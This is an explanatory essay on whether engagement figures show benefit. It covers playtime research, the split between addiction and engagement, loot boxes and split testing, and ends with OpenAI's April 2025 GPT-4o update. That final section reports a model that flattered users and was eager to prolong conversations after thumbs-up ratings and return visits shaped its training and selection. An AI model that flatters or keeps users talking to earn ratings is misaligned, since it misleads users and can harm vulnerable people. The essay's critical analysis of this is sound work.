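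Dividing players by age or gender may not reveal such a group. *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* finds that individuals differ in their play far more than demographic groups do. Looking at heavy players is more promising. Ballou and colleagues cite a study of high-intensity players of Rainbow Six: Siege, which found no link between playtime and quality of life in any type of player it identified. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study covers only one game. The Open Play surveys also asked about symptoms of gaming disorder at the start and end, so researchers can check whether playtime matters more for people with those symptoms.

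Researchers' dependence on companies for data is harder to fix. Publishers choose whether to take part, and one that suspected its game was hurting people would have good reason to decline. Those that take part also decide what to share. Nintendo provided data only for games it publishes, which made up 63% of the Switch playtime in the 2025 study. The companies had no say in the analysis, and the researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the results.

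Most of this research also comes from one small group of collaborators. They disclose their links to industry, which include Przybylski's place on an OpenAI expert council on well-being and AI in 2025. He donates any industry fees to charity. These links don't discredit the findings, but similar results from independent teams would be more convincing than another study by the same people.

### Reading benefit or harm from hours

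For the average adult player, hours played are a poor guide to well-being. If a studio's players go from one hour a day to two, the increase doesn't show that the game has made them happier or more miserable. The evidence is strongest for ordinary changes in playtime over a few weeks. It is weak for children, whom these studies excluded, for people who play most of the day, and for effects that build up over years.

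None of this research involved AI assistants, and time spent with an assistant could have quite different effects. But as with playtime, a developer who wants to count longer conversations as a sign of benefit would need separate evidence that they make people better off.

An AI assistant could adapt the PowerWash prompts by asking a random sample of users how they feel before a conversation and again partway through, then sending the answers to outside researchers. The first answer would give the developer a baseline, which a thumbs-up at the end doesn't provide. The developer would still need to ask again days later to find out whether any improvement in mood had lasted.

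## Asheron's Call and after: telling high engagement from compulsion

Averages like those in the Oxford studies don't reveal the few players who keep playing against their own wishes. To find them, researchers have to ask players whether they want to keep playing and what the game has displaced in their lives. But happy enthusiasts will also say yes to many of the obvious questions.

Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, tried to separate the questions that indicate addiction from those that indicate only enthusiasm. They surveyed 442 players of Asheron's Call, an online role-playing game, through a website devoted to the game. Their questionnaire covered seven signs from a general scheme for identifying behavioural addictions.

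### Core and peripheral signs

Factor analysis split the seven signs into two groups, but would have put them all in one if they all measured addiction. The first group contained conflict (with other people, or with work and social life), withdrawal (feeling bad when not playing), relapse (trying to cut down and failing), and play crowding out other activities, such as sleep. The second contained thinking about the game when away from it, euphoria, and playing more over time.

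Charlton and Danforth call the first group of signs core and the second peripheral. A keen amateur cellist might have every peripheral sign, humming her part at work, getting a thrill from concerts and practising more than she did last year, without anyone thinking she needs help. Charlton had already found a similar split among 404 students who filled in a paper questionnaire about computing in general, so the result doesn't depend on one game or its fans.

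In *Validating the distinction between computer addiction and engagement* (2010), Charlton and Danforth then built two 12-item scales, one for addiction and one for engagement, and gave both to 388 players. Personality explained about 20% of the differences in addiction scores but only 2% of the differences in engagement. Less emotionally stable players scored higher on addiction but not on engagement. This supports separating the two, although a single survey can't show whether emotional instability leads to addictive play or results from it.

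However, the two scores had a correlation of 0.44, so highly engaged players also tended to score higher on addiction. The researchers kept only statements that clearly belonged to one group, and neither final scale included a statement about playing more over time.

Charlton and Danforth also suggest that addiction develops in stages, with the peripheral signs appearing first. Their evidence is how many people reported each sign at a single point in time. The same pattern would appear if most enthusiasts never became addicted and a few people with other problems did. They accept that finding out would require following highly engaged players for longer.

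The core signs aren't rare either. Game Developer's *Research*, a news report on the 2007 survey, reports that half the respondents were short of sleep because of the game, more than 40% said their social life was suffering, and 30% said it got in the way of work. Respondents could agree with some of the statements if this had only "sometimes" happened, and a fan website probably attracts more addicted players than usual. One core sign is therefore weak evidence of compulsive use, but several together are much stronger evidence.

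### How counting every sign alike inflates the total

Many questionnaires add core and peripheral signs together. *Cognitive behavioral treatment for disordered gaming and problem gambling in adolescents* describes two ways of scoring a common questionnaire, which covers seven signs slightly different from those in the Asheron's Call survey. The first counts anyone with at least half the signs, whether core or peripheral, as a disordered gamer. The second requires all four core signs for addiction and two or three for disordered gaming. It classes people as merely engaged if they have all three peripheral signs and no more than one core sign.

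Suppose Ines and Tom each play an online game for 30 hours a week.

| Sign | Kind | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the game all day | Peripheral | Yes | No |
| Plays more than before | Peripheral | Yes | No |
| Plays to lift a low mood | Peripheral | Yes | No |
| Has had arguments about playing | Core | Yes | Yes |
| Feels bad when unable to play | Core | No | Yes |
| Has tried to cut down and failed | Core | No | Yes |
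| Has neglected important things | Core | No | Yes |

Ines and Tom play the same number of hours and both score four out of seven, so the first method counts both as disordered. The second method classes Ines as engaged and Tom as addicted. Tom shows little enthusiasm, but *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction* (2015) points out that people can be addicted without being highly engaged.

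Players like Ines can add a lot to the total because some peripheral signs are so common. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* (Ballou and Van Rooij, 2021) cites a sample in which 77.3% of players reported being preoccupied with games. A sign that common does little to identify the players in trouble, but it moves everyone who has it one step closer to the threshold. Charlton told reporters that including the peripheral signs gives a result "10% higher than is correct", though it isn't clear whether this means ten percentage points or a tenth.

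The distinction matters less for studying how problem gaming relates to well-being than for estimating how common problem gaming is, because prevalence depends entirely on which players meet the cutoff, while a correlation uses every player's score. Ballou and Van Rooij gave 424 Dutch and Flemish players five questionnaires about problem gaming and three about well-being, then ran 972 defensible versions of the analysis. In the median version, a player who scored one standard deviation higher on problem gaming scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on well-being. Adding the peripheral signs to the core ones barely changed the relationship.

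One peripheral sign, playing to escape, was the best single predictor of low well-being. Ballou and Van Rooij suspect that it partly measures whether people have problems to escape from. Weekly playtime, which averaged about 23 hours, explained almost none of the variation in well-being.

### Wanting to play and having to play

Researchers can also ask players what kind of attachment they have to games. Przybylski, Weinstein and colleagues (2009), in *Having to versus Wanting to Play*, used Robert Vallerand's model of passion, which *On the Determinants and Outcomes of Passion for Playing Pokémon Go* summarises. A passion is an activity that people love, consider important, spend a lot of time on and see as part of who they are. A harmonious passion fits in with the rest of their life, while an obsessive passion is one they lack control over and that conflicts with the rest of their life.

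Przybylski and colleagues describe the difference between high engagement and compulsion as wanting to play versus having to play. The urge that Berridge and Robinson call "wanting" is closer to having to play. According to ShockMD's blog post *It's Not The Video Game It's The Player That's The Problem* (2009), the study surveyed 1,324 members of an online community once, mostly males, aged 18 to 43.

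Players whose psychological needs were poorly met in daily life had more obsessive passion for games, played more, enjoyed games less and felt more tense afterwards. Players whose needs were well met had more harmonious passion, enjoyed games more and felt more energetic afterwards, but played no more or less than others. PENS instead measures how well the game itself meets the same needs.

Heavy play was associated with lower well-being only to the extent that players had an obsessive passion. That could help explain why the Oxford studies found so little connection on average between hours played and well-being.

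The survey doesn't establish that obsessive passion makes people unhappy. Once the researchers accounted for how well players' needs were met in daily life, passion had only a small relationship with overall well-being. Unmet needs may cause both the obsessive play and the unhappiness. A studio that found it had many obsessive players wouldn't know whether its game had made them obsessive or had attracted people who already were.

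### Gaming disorder and the objections to it

The World Health Organization (WHO) recognised gaming disorder in 2019 in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the disorder as a pattern of play in which a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite negative consequences. The pattern must significantly impair the person's functioning in an important area such as family life, education or work, and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

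Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, has listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, with a threshold of any five of nine signs. According to a review cited by Ballou and Van Rooij, four of the nine are probably peripheral: preoccupation, playing more over time, lying about it and playing to relieve a bad mood. A player could therefore meet the threshold with those four and just one other sign. WHO's three criteria include none of the four.

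Critics still objected to WHO's diagnosis. Information Age's *gaming disorder now official* describes a paper by more than 30 researchers who accepted that gaming is a problem for some people but thought the scientific basis for the diagnosis was weak. Some critics fear that doctors and parents will treat an ordinary hobby as an illness. Another objection is that problem gaming may be a symptom of another disorder. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore which concluded that problem gaming was better understood as a consequence of other disorders, especially mood disorders and ADHD. The games industry, which had an obvious motive, also opposed the diagnosis.

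Most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported it, according to Musetti and colleagues. Their best answer to the first objection is that the diagnosis requires impairment, so Ines wouldn't qualify however many hours she played. WHO adds that clinics in many parts of the world were already treating people with the same problems. *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder* argues that a shared definition gives clinicians a reference point and makes data from different countries easier to compare.

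This answer works better in a clinic than in a survey. A clinician can ask what happened at work and whether gaming caused it, but a survey only records whether someone ticked "agree". The second objection is stronger, though it concerns treatment more than measurement. If depression is driving Tom's gaming, he still can't stop, but taking the game away may not help him much.

### Prevalence figures from 2025 and 2026

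Researchers still disagree about how common internet gaming disorder is. Poon, Soh and colleagues reviewed nine meta-analyses (*Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder*, 2026) and found a median estimate of 6.2%, with the middle half of the estimates between 4.25% and 8.3%. A prevalence figure is hard to interpret without knowing who was sampled, because in the three meta-analyses that separated gamers from the general population, the median was 8.2% for gamers and 3.1% for the general population.

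The choice of diagnostic manual matters too, but its effect has no consistent direction. *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* (de Ternay, Simon and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of Swiss men at compulsory army recruitment. The other two rows of the table come from *Introjected regulation is the primary predictor of gaming disorder symptoms* (2026) and from a study that *Unraveling the Complexity of Internet Addiction* (2025) summarises.

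| People surveyed | Meeting DSM-5 criteria | Meeting ICD-11 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2,620 young Swiss men | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 1,060 Polish adolescents | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| 188 adolescents | 38.8% | 6.4% |

The last group wasn't a cross-section of the public. All 12 of its members who met the ICD-11 criteria also met the DSM-5 criteria, as one would expect if the ICD-11 were simply stricter. The Swiss results don't fit that explanation, because only 30 of the 63 men who met the ICD-11 criteria were among the 95 who met the DSM-5 criteria. Some of the mismatch may come from men who skipped questions. Even so, the two sets of criteria seem to identify partly different people, and a studio that used only one of them to find players in difficulty would miss many whom the other would find.

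The order was reversed in the Polish survey, possibly because of how the researchers scored the questionnaires. On the ICD-11 questionnaire, they counted people who gave one of the two highest answers to every question, while on the DSM-5 questionnaire they counted people whose total reached 36.

People also move in and out of the category. Musetti and colleagues describe a study in which the overall rate stayed about the same for a year, but 60.4% of the players with a diagnosis had a different status by the end. The researchers thought this might be because many of the cases were mild. A company that surveys its users only once therefore can't distinguish a bad few months from a lasting problem.

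### Would you take that time back?

Neither the Asheron's Call scales nor the two manuals' criteria include regret. Asking players "Would you take back the time you spent playing last week?" shows how they judge their own play, without assuming that thinking about a game or playing for long hours is a bad sign. The question also suits a delayed rating, since players can answer it after a night's sleep.

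Hindsight can distort how players judge their own play. A student who plays every evening in May and then fails an exam will probably regret those evenings. If she had passed, she might remember them as a sensible way to unwind. The exam result affects her judgment of the play, but not how compulsive it was.

Guilt can also bias what players say they regret. Someone raised to think games are childish may regret a pleasant, restful evening of play that he would have defended if he had spent it reading a thriller. A player who has spent 2,000 hours on one game can have the opposite bias, because he has a strong reason not to call them wasted.

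A researcher could reduce these effects by asking about a particular session the next day and again a month later. Asking the same people about television would give a baseline for how guilty they feel about leisure in general. The researcher could also ask what they would have done instead. Answers like "slept" or "finished my tax return" suggest a real loss, while "something more worthwhile" may just reflect guilt.

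### What happens when play stops

The surveys described so far relied on players' memories of withdrawal and relapse. In an abstinence study, researchers would ask players to stop playing for a week or two, then record how they felt and whether they managed to stop.

A player can miss a game without being compelled to play it. Two statements in the Asheron's Call questionnaire sound alike, but hating to go more than a few days without playing is on the engagement scale, and feeling agitated when not playing is on the addiction scale. Many players miss the game partly as they would miss a friend, because stopping cuts them off from their teammates. Abstinence studies therefore need a comparison group of people who give up some other sociable hobby.

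They also need to record whether players feel relief when they can't play. Suppose a fault shuts down Ines and Tom's game for a week. Ines is cross on the first evening, misses her team, goes to the cinema twice and logs in on the day the game returns. If asked about the previous month, she would say she'd still play nearly all of her 30 hours a week. Tom is restless for two days and then starts sleeping better. He decides to stay away, but within a fortnight he is back to 30 hours a week, and he wishes he weren't playing 20 of them.

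Both players count as retained. A simple measure of distress wouldn't separate them well either, since both were unhappy at first. Tom differs in that he felt better without the game, meant to stop and couldn't.

Abstinence studies that rely on volunteers can make stopping look easier than it is, because people who dread stopping are the least likely to sign up and the most likely to drop out. A studio could also ask players who return after a long gap whether the break was deliberate and whether they had meant to come back, which wouldn't require anyone to stop playing.

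The University of Bolton's *Refining criteria for computer-related addictions* mentions a 2011 article that used Charlton and Danforth's distinction to show developers how they could make addiction less likely by adjusting a game's rewards.

### Which questions suit an AI assistant

Charlton and Danforth suggest adapting their scales to other activities by changing the name of the activity in each statement, then checking that the new version works. Only some of the statements would still apply to an assistant.

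The statements about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, neglecting important things and arguments at home also apply to AI assistants. These statements, and the one about using the game to escape from socialising, would be most useful for people who talk to an assistant for company or entertainment. The statement about spending more than one can afford matters less for a flat subscription than for games with gambling-like purchases.

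"Interfered with my work" is a sign of trouble in a game, but many people use an assistant to do their work. A developer would need to ask something narrower, such as whether people had kept chatting when they meant to get on with a task. Agitation at losing access is also ambiguous, because a programmer who is cut off an hour before a deadline will be agitated, as she would be if the electricity failed. If she uses the assistant more each month, that may only mean that it can do more of her job.

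Several of the engagement statements would make little sense for AI assistants. Few people care about being good at using an assistant as they care about being good at a game, or enjoy the challenge of learning to use one. People may say it would matter if they could never use an assistant again simply because it is useful, whether or not they enjoy it or feel compelled to use it.

The regret question works for a three-hour conversation that ended at two in the morning, but it is pointless for someone who spent 20 seconds converting ounces to grams. It also needs careful wording, because a user who followed bad advice may regret the advice without regretting the time. The day after a long session, a developer could ask a random sample of users, "Did you spend longer on this than you wanted to?" Some would say yes because the assistant was slow or kept misunderstanding them, so the developer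 would also have to ask why they carried on.

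## Loot boxes: games tuned to spending and return visits

A player who keeps returning against his own wishes still raises a studio's retention and, if he pays, its revenue. This problem is most visible in games that sell loot boxes, which are virtual containers of items the game picks at random, such as weapons, costumes or new characters. Players earn some boxes by playing and buy others, either directly or with a virtual currency that costs real money.

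In *What Makes Players Pay?*, Amano and Simonov (2024) analysed the complete records of a Japanese mobile puzzle game with 2.5 million players. The players worked through 173 stages using characters they had collected, and opened loot boxes to get better ones. A box normally cost five coins. Twelve coins often sold for $8.10, which made a box about $3.40. Loot boxes accounted for 96% of players' spending in the game.

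### Reward schedules

*Behavioral Game Design* (2001) introduced many designers to reinforcement schedules, the rules for when an action earns a reward. Hopson wrote the essay before the Halo 2 study, while he was still a psychology student. On a fixed ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, such as an extra life for every 20 kills. Players tend to pause after each reward because the next one is a long way off, and some stop playing. On a variable ratio schedule, the number changes each time and players know only the average. Any kill might bring the reward, so they keep going. Hopson writes that, of the schedules he covers, this one produces the highest overall rate of activity.

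A paid loot box works in much the same way, with purchases in place of kills. Suppose 1% of boxes contain the character a player wants. She will need 100 boxes on average, but about 37% of players will still not have the character after opening 100. Those players can expect to need another 100, because each box still has a 1% chance however many they have opened.

The essay includes recipes for making players "play hard" and "play forever", and critics have called it creepy. In *10 Years of Behavioral Game Design with Bungie's Research Boss* (2012), Hopson replies that enthusiasts and critics both exaggerate how powerful these techniques are. A coffee shop's loyalty card is also a reinforcement schedule, and few people think customers are helpless against it. Every game rewards players in some pattern, whether or not its designers planned one. Hopson considers a reward scheme ethical if the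 designer believes players will have more fun pursuing the reward than they would otherwise. This test seems reasonable, but a studio can't apply it using only sales and return visits.

### Daily bonuses, streaks and coins

Other rewards follow a fixed interval schedule, becoming available once a set period has passed. Players check more and more often as that time approaches. Ben Lewis-Evans of Epic Games gave the daily login bonus as an example in a talk that Shacknews covered in *GDC 2017 Epic Games Ben Lewis Evans on player psychology and rewards*.

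A streak counts how many days in a row someone has played and resets to zero if they miss one. This adds what psychologists call avoidance, which means acting to prevent something bad. Hopson's example is Ultima Online, an online role-playing game in which players had to visit their houses regularly to keep them from decaying. He points out that this saves developers from having to keep supplying new rewards. Someone with a 60-day streak may open a game only to protect it, and that visit will count toward the retention figure like any other.

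Critics describe some of these features as manipulative design patterns, meaning designs that steer people into choices they would probably reject if they understood them. Virtual currency is a common example because it obscures prices. In the puzzle game, a coin cost from about 60 cents to $1.20, depending on how many the player bought. Someone who bought 12 coins could open two boxes at the normal price and have two coins left, too few for a third. The game's tutorial also encouraged new players to open a box. But ordinary shops use bulk discounts and free samples too, so it's hard to distinguish manipulation from normal salesmanship.

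### Keeping the version that earns more

Studios keep adjusting many games after release. In a split test, a studio assigns players at random to two versions of a game, compares retention or revenue, and keeps the version that does better. Random assignment avoids a weakness of the Division study, which compared players who behaved differently but could also have differed in other ways. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their results comes from the version they played. But the studio learns only how the versions affect the outcomes it measures.

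Suppose a studio gives 10,000 new players version A of a puzzle game and another 10,000 version B, which adds a login streak and a loot box sold only in the evenings. After 30 days, the studio takes the less usual step of asking the remaining players how much they enjoyed their last session.

| Result after 30 days | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Players still returning | 1,000 | 1,200 |
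| Revenue | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Average enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Version B has higher retention and revenue, so a studio that looked only at those two measures would release it to everyone. But the extra $3,000 could come from just 30 people who each spent $100 more. The average enjoyment score could also be lower without anyone enjoying the game less, because version B kept about 200 more players, who may have been the least enthusiastic. However, if the other 1,000 still gave an average of 5.4, the extra 200 would have to average 1.8 for the overall average to fall to 4.8. Either the new features are retaining people who get almost no pleasure from the game, or they have made it worse for people who would have stayed anyway.

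Retention and revenue can also move in opposite directions. Amano and Simonov simulated a harder version of their puzzle game, in which players needed good characters more. The company earned more from its heaviest spenders, but other players became much less engaged. The company could have spotted the problem with that change by tracking both measures, but the studio in the example could not have spotted the problem with version B that way.

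### Links with problem gambling

Loot boxes resemble gambling because people pay for an uncertain prize. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 adult gamers recruited on Reddit. The survey included nine standard questions about problem gambling, such as whether people had borrowed money to gamble. Problem gamblers typically spent around $20 to $40 a month on loot boxes, while people with no gambling problems spent around $1 to $10. The severity of people's gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending but only 0.4% of the variation in other in-game spending, so problem gamblers weren't simply spending more on everything in games.

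The recruitment message mentioned loot boxes and gambling, which may have affected who took part and what they reported. Zendle and Cairns therefore repeated the survey with 1,172 gamers who didn't know its purpose, and found almost the same result (*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, 2019). *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) reports a stronger link among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, accounting for 12% of the variation.

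Later reviews found nearly the same correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.26. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues, 2021) found a positive relationship in 12 of 13 publications, with an average correlation of 0.27. A correlation this size leaves about 93% of the variation unexplained, so heavy loot box spending is a poor way to identify an individual problem gambler.

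Not every study finds a link between spending and problem gambling. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.06 for gacha games, in which players collect characters through random draws. That correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Do loot boxes lead to gambling?

The correlation could arise because loot boxes get people used to gambling, or because they attract people who already gamble too much. Zendle and Cairns argue that either case may be good reason to regulate loot boxes. If the boxes only attract problem gamblers, studios still profit from those people's difficulties.

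There is some direct evidence that loot boxes attract problem gamblers. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed from a game* reports that problem gamblers spent less in Heroes of the Storm after it stopped selling loot boxes, though the drop was not statistically significant in one of the stricter analyses.

Researchers have followed people who didn't gamble at the start of a study to test whether buying loot boxes comes before gambling. Brooks and Clark (2023) surveyed adults aged 18 to 25 twice, six months apart, for *The gamblers of the future?*. Among those who didn't gamble at the first survey, people who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started by the second. Spending on items that weren't random showed no such link.

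*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) repeated the study in British Columbia with less success. Only 54 of the non-gamblers completed the second survey, and just seven of them had started gambling, too few to show whether loot boxes mattered. Palmer and colleagues found support for a link when they started their analysis from the earlier study's results, but that isn't independent confirmation. Loot box spending did predict how much money people later gambled. People who dropped out had spent more on loot boxes than those who stayed, so the study lost some of its most relevant participants.

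A one-year Belgian study also found that teenagers who used gambling-like features in games were more likely to bet real money later, according to Taylor & Francis' *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements*. The publisher mentions more than 2,000 young gamers, but according to Science Media Centre Spain, just over 500 were followed for the whole year.

Even a large study of this kind couldn't rule out that a taste for risk leads people to both loot boxes and gambling. A 17-year-old who likes taking risks can buy loot boxes today but may have to wait until she is older to enter a casino. She would buy loot boxes first even if they had no influence on her gambling. On current evidence, loot boxes probably draw extra money from people with gambling problems, and it's plausible but unproven that they create new gamblers.

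### Does spending reveal value?

The games industry defends loot boxes by arguing that people pay for them because they value them. Economists call this kind of argument revealed preference. If someone spends $3.40 on a box instead of a coffee, the box must be worth at least that much to her. On this view, the heaviest spenders are the biggest fans.

Amano and Simonov tested this by separating two reasons for opening a box. A box has functional value if it might contain a character that helps the player win. Direct value covers every other reason, including the thrill of finding out what is inside. Because the contents are random, similar players got different characters, and the researchers could compare what they did next. Most players played more after getting a useful character, but heavy spenders who already had a good collection hardly changed their behavior.

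Just 1.5% of players provided 90% of the revenue. For everyone else, functional value made up almost 90% of what a box was worth, which supports the industry's argument. For the heavy spenders, direct value made up 97%. They valued playing the game 2.7 times as much as other players did but valued the boxes about 90 times as much, so their enthusiasm for the game explains little of their spending. By the late stages, a player had to open 50 to 60 boxes to raise her chance of winning by one percentage point, which would cost about $170 if she paid for them all. One person bought nearly 50,000 coins, worth about $30,000 even at the cheapest rate.

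The industry could reply that a thrill is worth paying for even if nothing useful comes of it, as with a roller coaster ride. Amano and Simonov can't test this with their model, because they infer how much people value something from how often they choose it. What they call thrill could also include habit, or an urge that the player hates. They found that opening one box made people more likely to open another, and that this effect was about twice as strong in heavy spenders. The same pattern would appear whether players were enjoying themselves or unable to stop.

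Heavy spenders' accounts suggest that at least some are in the second position. Amano and Simonov quote a player of another game who spent $16,000 and described becoming a gambling addict. One angry player's account is weak evidence, but a survey of 1,495 loot box buyers, *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, linked risky buying to lower well-being and to buying boxes for distraction or out of compulsion. *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 10% of paying adolescents made over 60% of purchases. These adolescents were more likely to have symptoms of gaming and gambling disorders, regardless of their family's finances.

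Functional value also poses a problem, even for ordinary players. The puzzle game had an especially hard stage about every fourth level, and players opened more boxes there. The studio set the difficulty and also sold the boxes that helped players past it. A purchase at that point shows that the player would rather pay than stay stuck, but she might have preferred a game where she didn't get stuck.

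### Bans, warnings and published odds

Governments disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling. Belgium decided in 2018 that any box people could buy with real money was gambling. A Dutch court effectively accepted the argument from functional value in 2022, when it ruled that the player packs in the football game FIFA 22 were not a game of chance on their own, because people mostly used the contents to play football.

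Britain also concluded in 2022 that loot boxes fell outside its gambling law, and left the industry to follow its own guidance from 2023. On 4 December 2026 the government said this had not fully protected children. *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 2,500 children, 45% of whom had spent money on loot boxes. The government wants better age checks, clearer information and regular reporting. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider legislation if progress is slow.

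The European Commission went further on 11 November 2026 and proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would stop games selling loot boxes to under-18s and make them show what virtual currency costs in real money. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a text (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*).

Some regulators have tried disclosure instead, and China has required companies to publish the odds. The puzzle game showed players the odds before every purchase, and 1.5% of them still provided nearly all the revenue, though players might have spent even more without the disclosure. A studio could test this by showing the odds for the same box to one random group and hiding them from another. But disclosure can only correct a mistaken belief about the odds, so it won't help someone who knows her chances and keeps buying.

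Amano and Simonov favour spending caps. In their simulations, banning loot boxes reduced the value ordinary players got from the game by about a quarter, while a cap preserved most of the boxes' functional value and stopped the company from profiting from overspending.

### Purchases as evidence of preference

A purchase record shows what someone chose at one moment from the options a studio gave them. If an ordinary player occasionally buys a box to get past a hard stage, the purchase is fair evidence that she wanted the help. Purchases are much weaker evidence of what heavy spenders want, though these players dominate the revenue figures, and weaker still when the studio keeps whichever design sells the most.

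Other behaviour can reveal what players want on reflection. A player might set herself a $20 monthly spending limit on Sunday, then try to remove it on Friday night. The two actions conflict, but a revenue figure includes only what she spends on Friday. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), a leaked draft of the European proposal would let all players switch off loot boxes and "addictive" features. If many heavy spenders did so, it would be hard to argue that their spending had shown what they wanted.

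An AI developer that runs split tests on return visits could collect the same kind of evidence by letting users set a daily time limit or turn off reminders. It would then need to count a user who sticks to her limit as a success, even though she uses the assistant less.

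## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT much as a studio chooses a version of a mobile game, by giving candidates to small groups of users and comparing the results. The chosen version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but said little about return visits. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), discusses them, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

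### How thumbs entered the reward

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals. These include whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

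For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gives no weights in either post, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.70 and a flattering answer 0.60, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.60 and 0.85. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.65. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.66, even though the primary signal still favours the honest one. Training then pushes the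 model towards flattery on similar questions.

A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since the user may have got what they needed or may just have enjoyed being told they were right.

### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the split test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

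The split test was a weaker check than it appears. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in a test, even if its answers are no better. Predicted competence in The Division would be an equally weak check on changes designed to raise that prediction.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the new model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees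 said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a formal test result, but they give different impressions of how much warning the company had.

The update had good test results, but OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of its testers' impressions. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

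### Return visits and version HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that return visits counted in favour of the version OpenAI chose. Engineers had made many candidates and narrowed them to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the split test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

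OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023. Nick Turley, who ran the product, recalled that this was controversial because the company's researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations than about how many people used them. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. In its own account, OpenAI says only that it compares "usage patterns," among other things, in split tests.

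OpenAI trained the model on thumbs ratings. According to the employees, return visits helped decide which finished version the company released, but neither account says that OpenAI trained the model on them. Choosing among a handful of versions optimises much more weakly than training, but it still favours whatever brings people back, including a habit of prolonging conversations.

The split test couldn't show why people returned to HH. The update was also meant to make the model better at science and coding, so some users may have come back for better answers despite the flattery.

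### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

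The complaints don't show what most users thought. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who aren't a random sample, and neither are the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most people may have liked HH, as the split test suggested, and the company may still have been right to withdraw it.

The rollback didn't remove the problem. OpenAI said the restored model had "more balanced behavior", but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored model was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. HH was available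 for only a few days, so it can't explain most harm that built up over weeks or months.

### Thumbs, return visits and testers compared with games research

Like the fun rating at the end of a playtest, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is given in the moment, without a reason. Hopson's playtesters were polite to their hosts, but users alone with a chatbot have less reason to be polite. Their ratings have a different bias, because the product can praise the person rating it. A playtest would be worthless if the moderator praised each player's talent just before asking for a score, and HH could do something similar in every reply.

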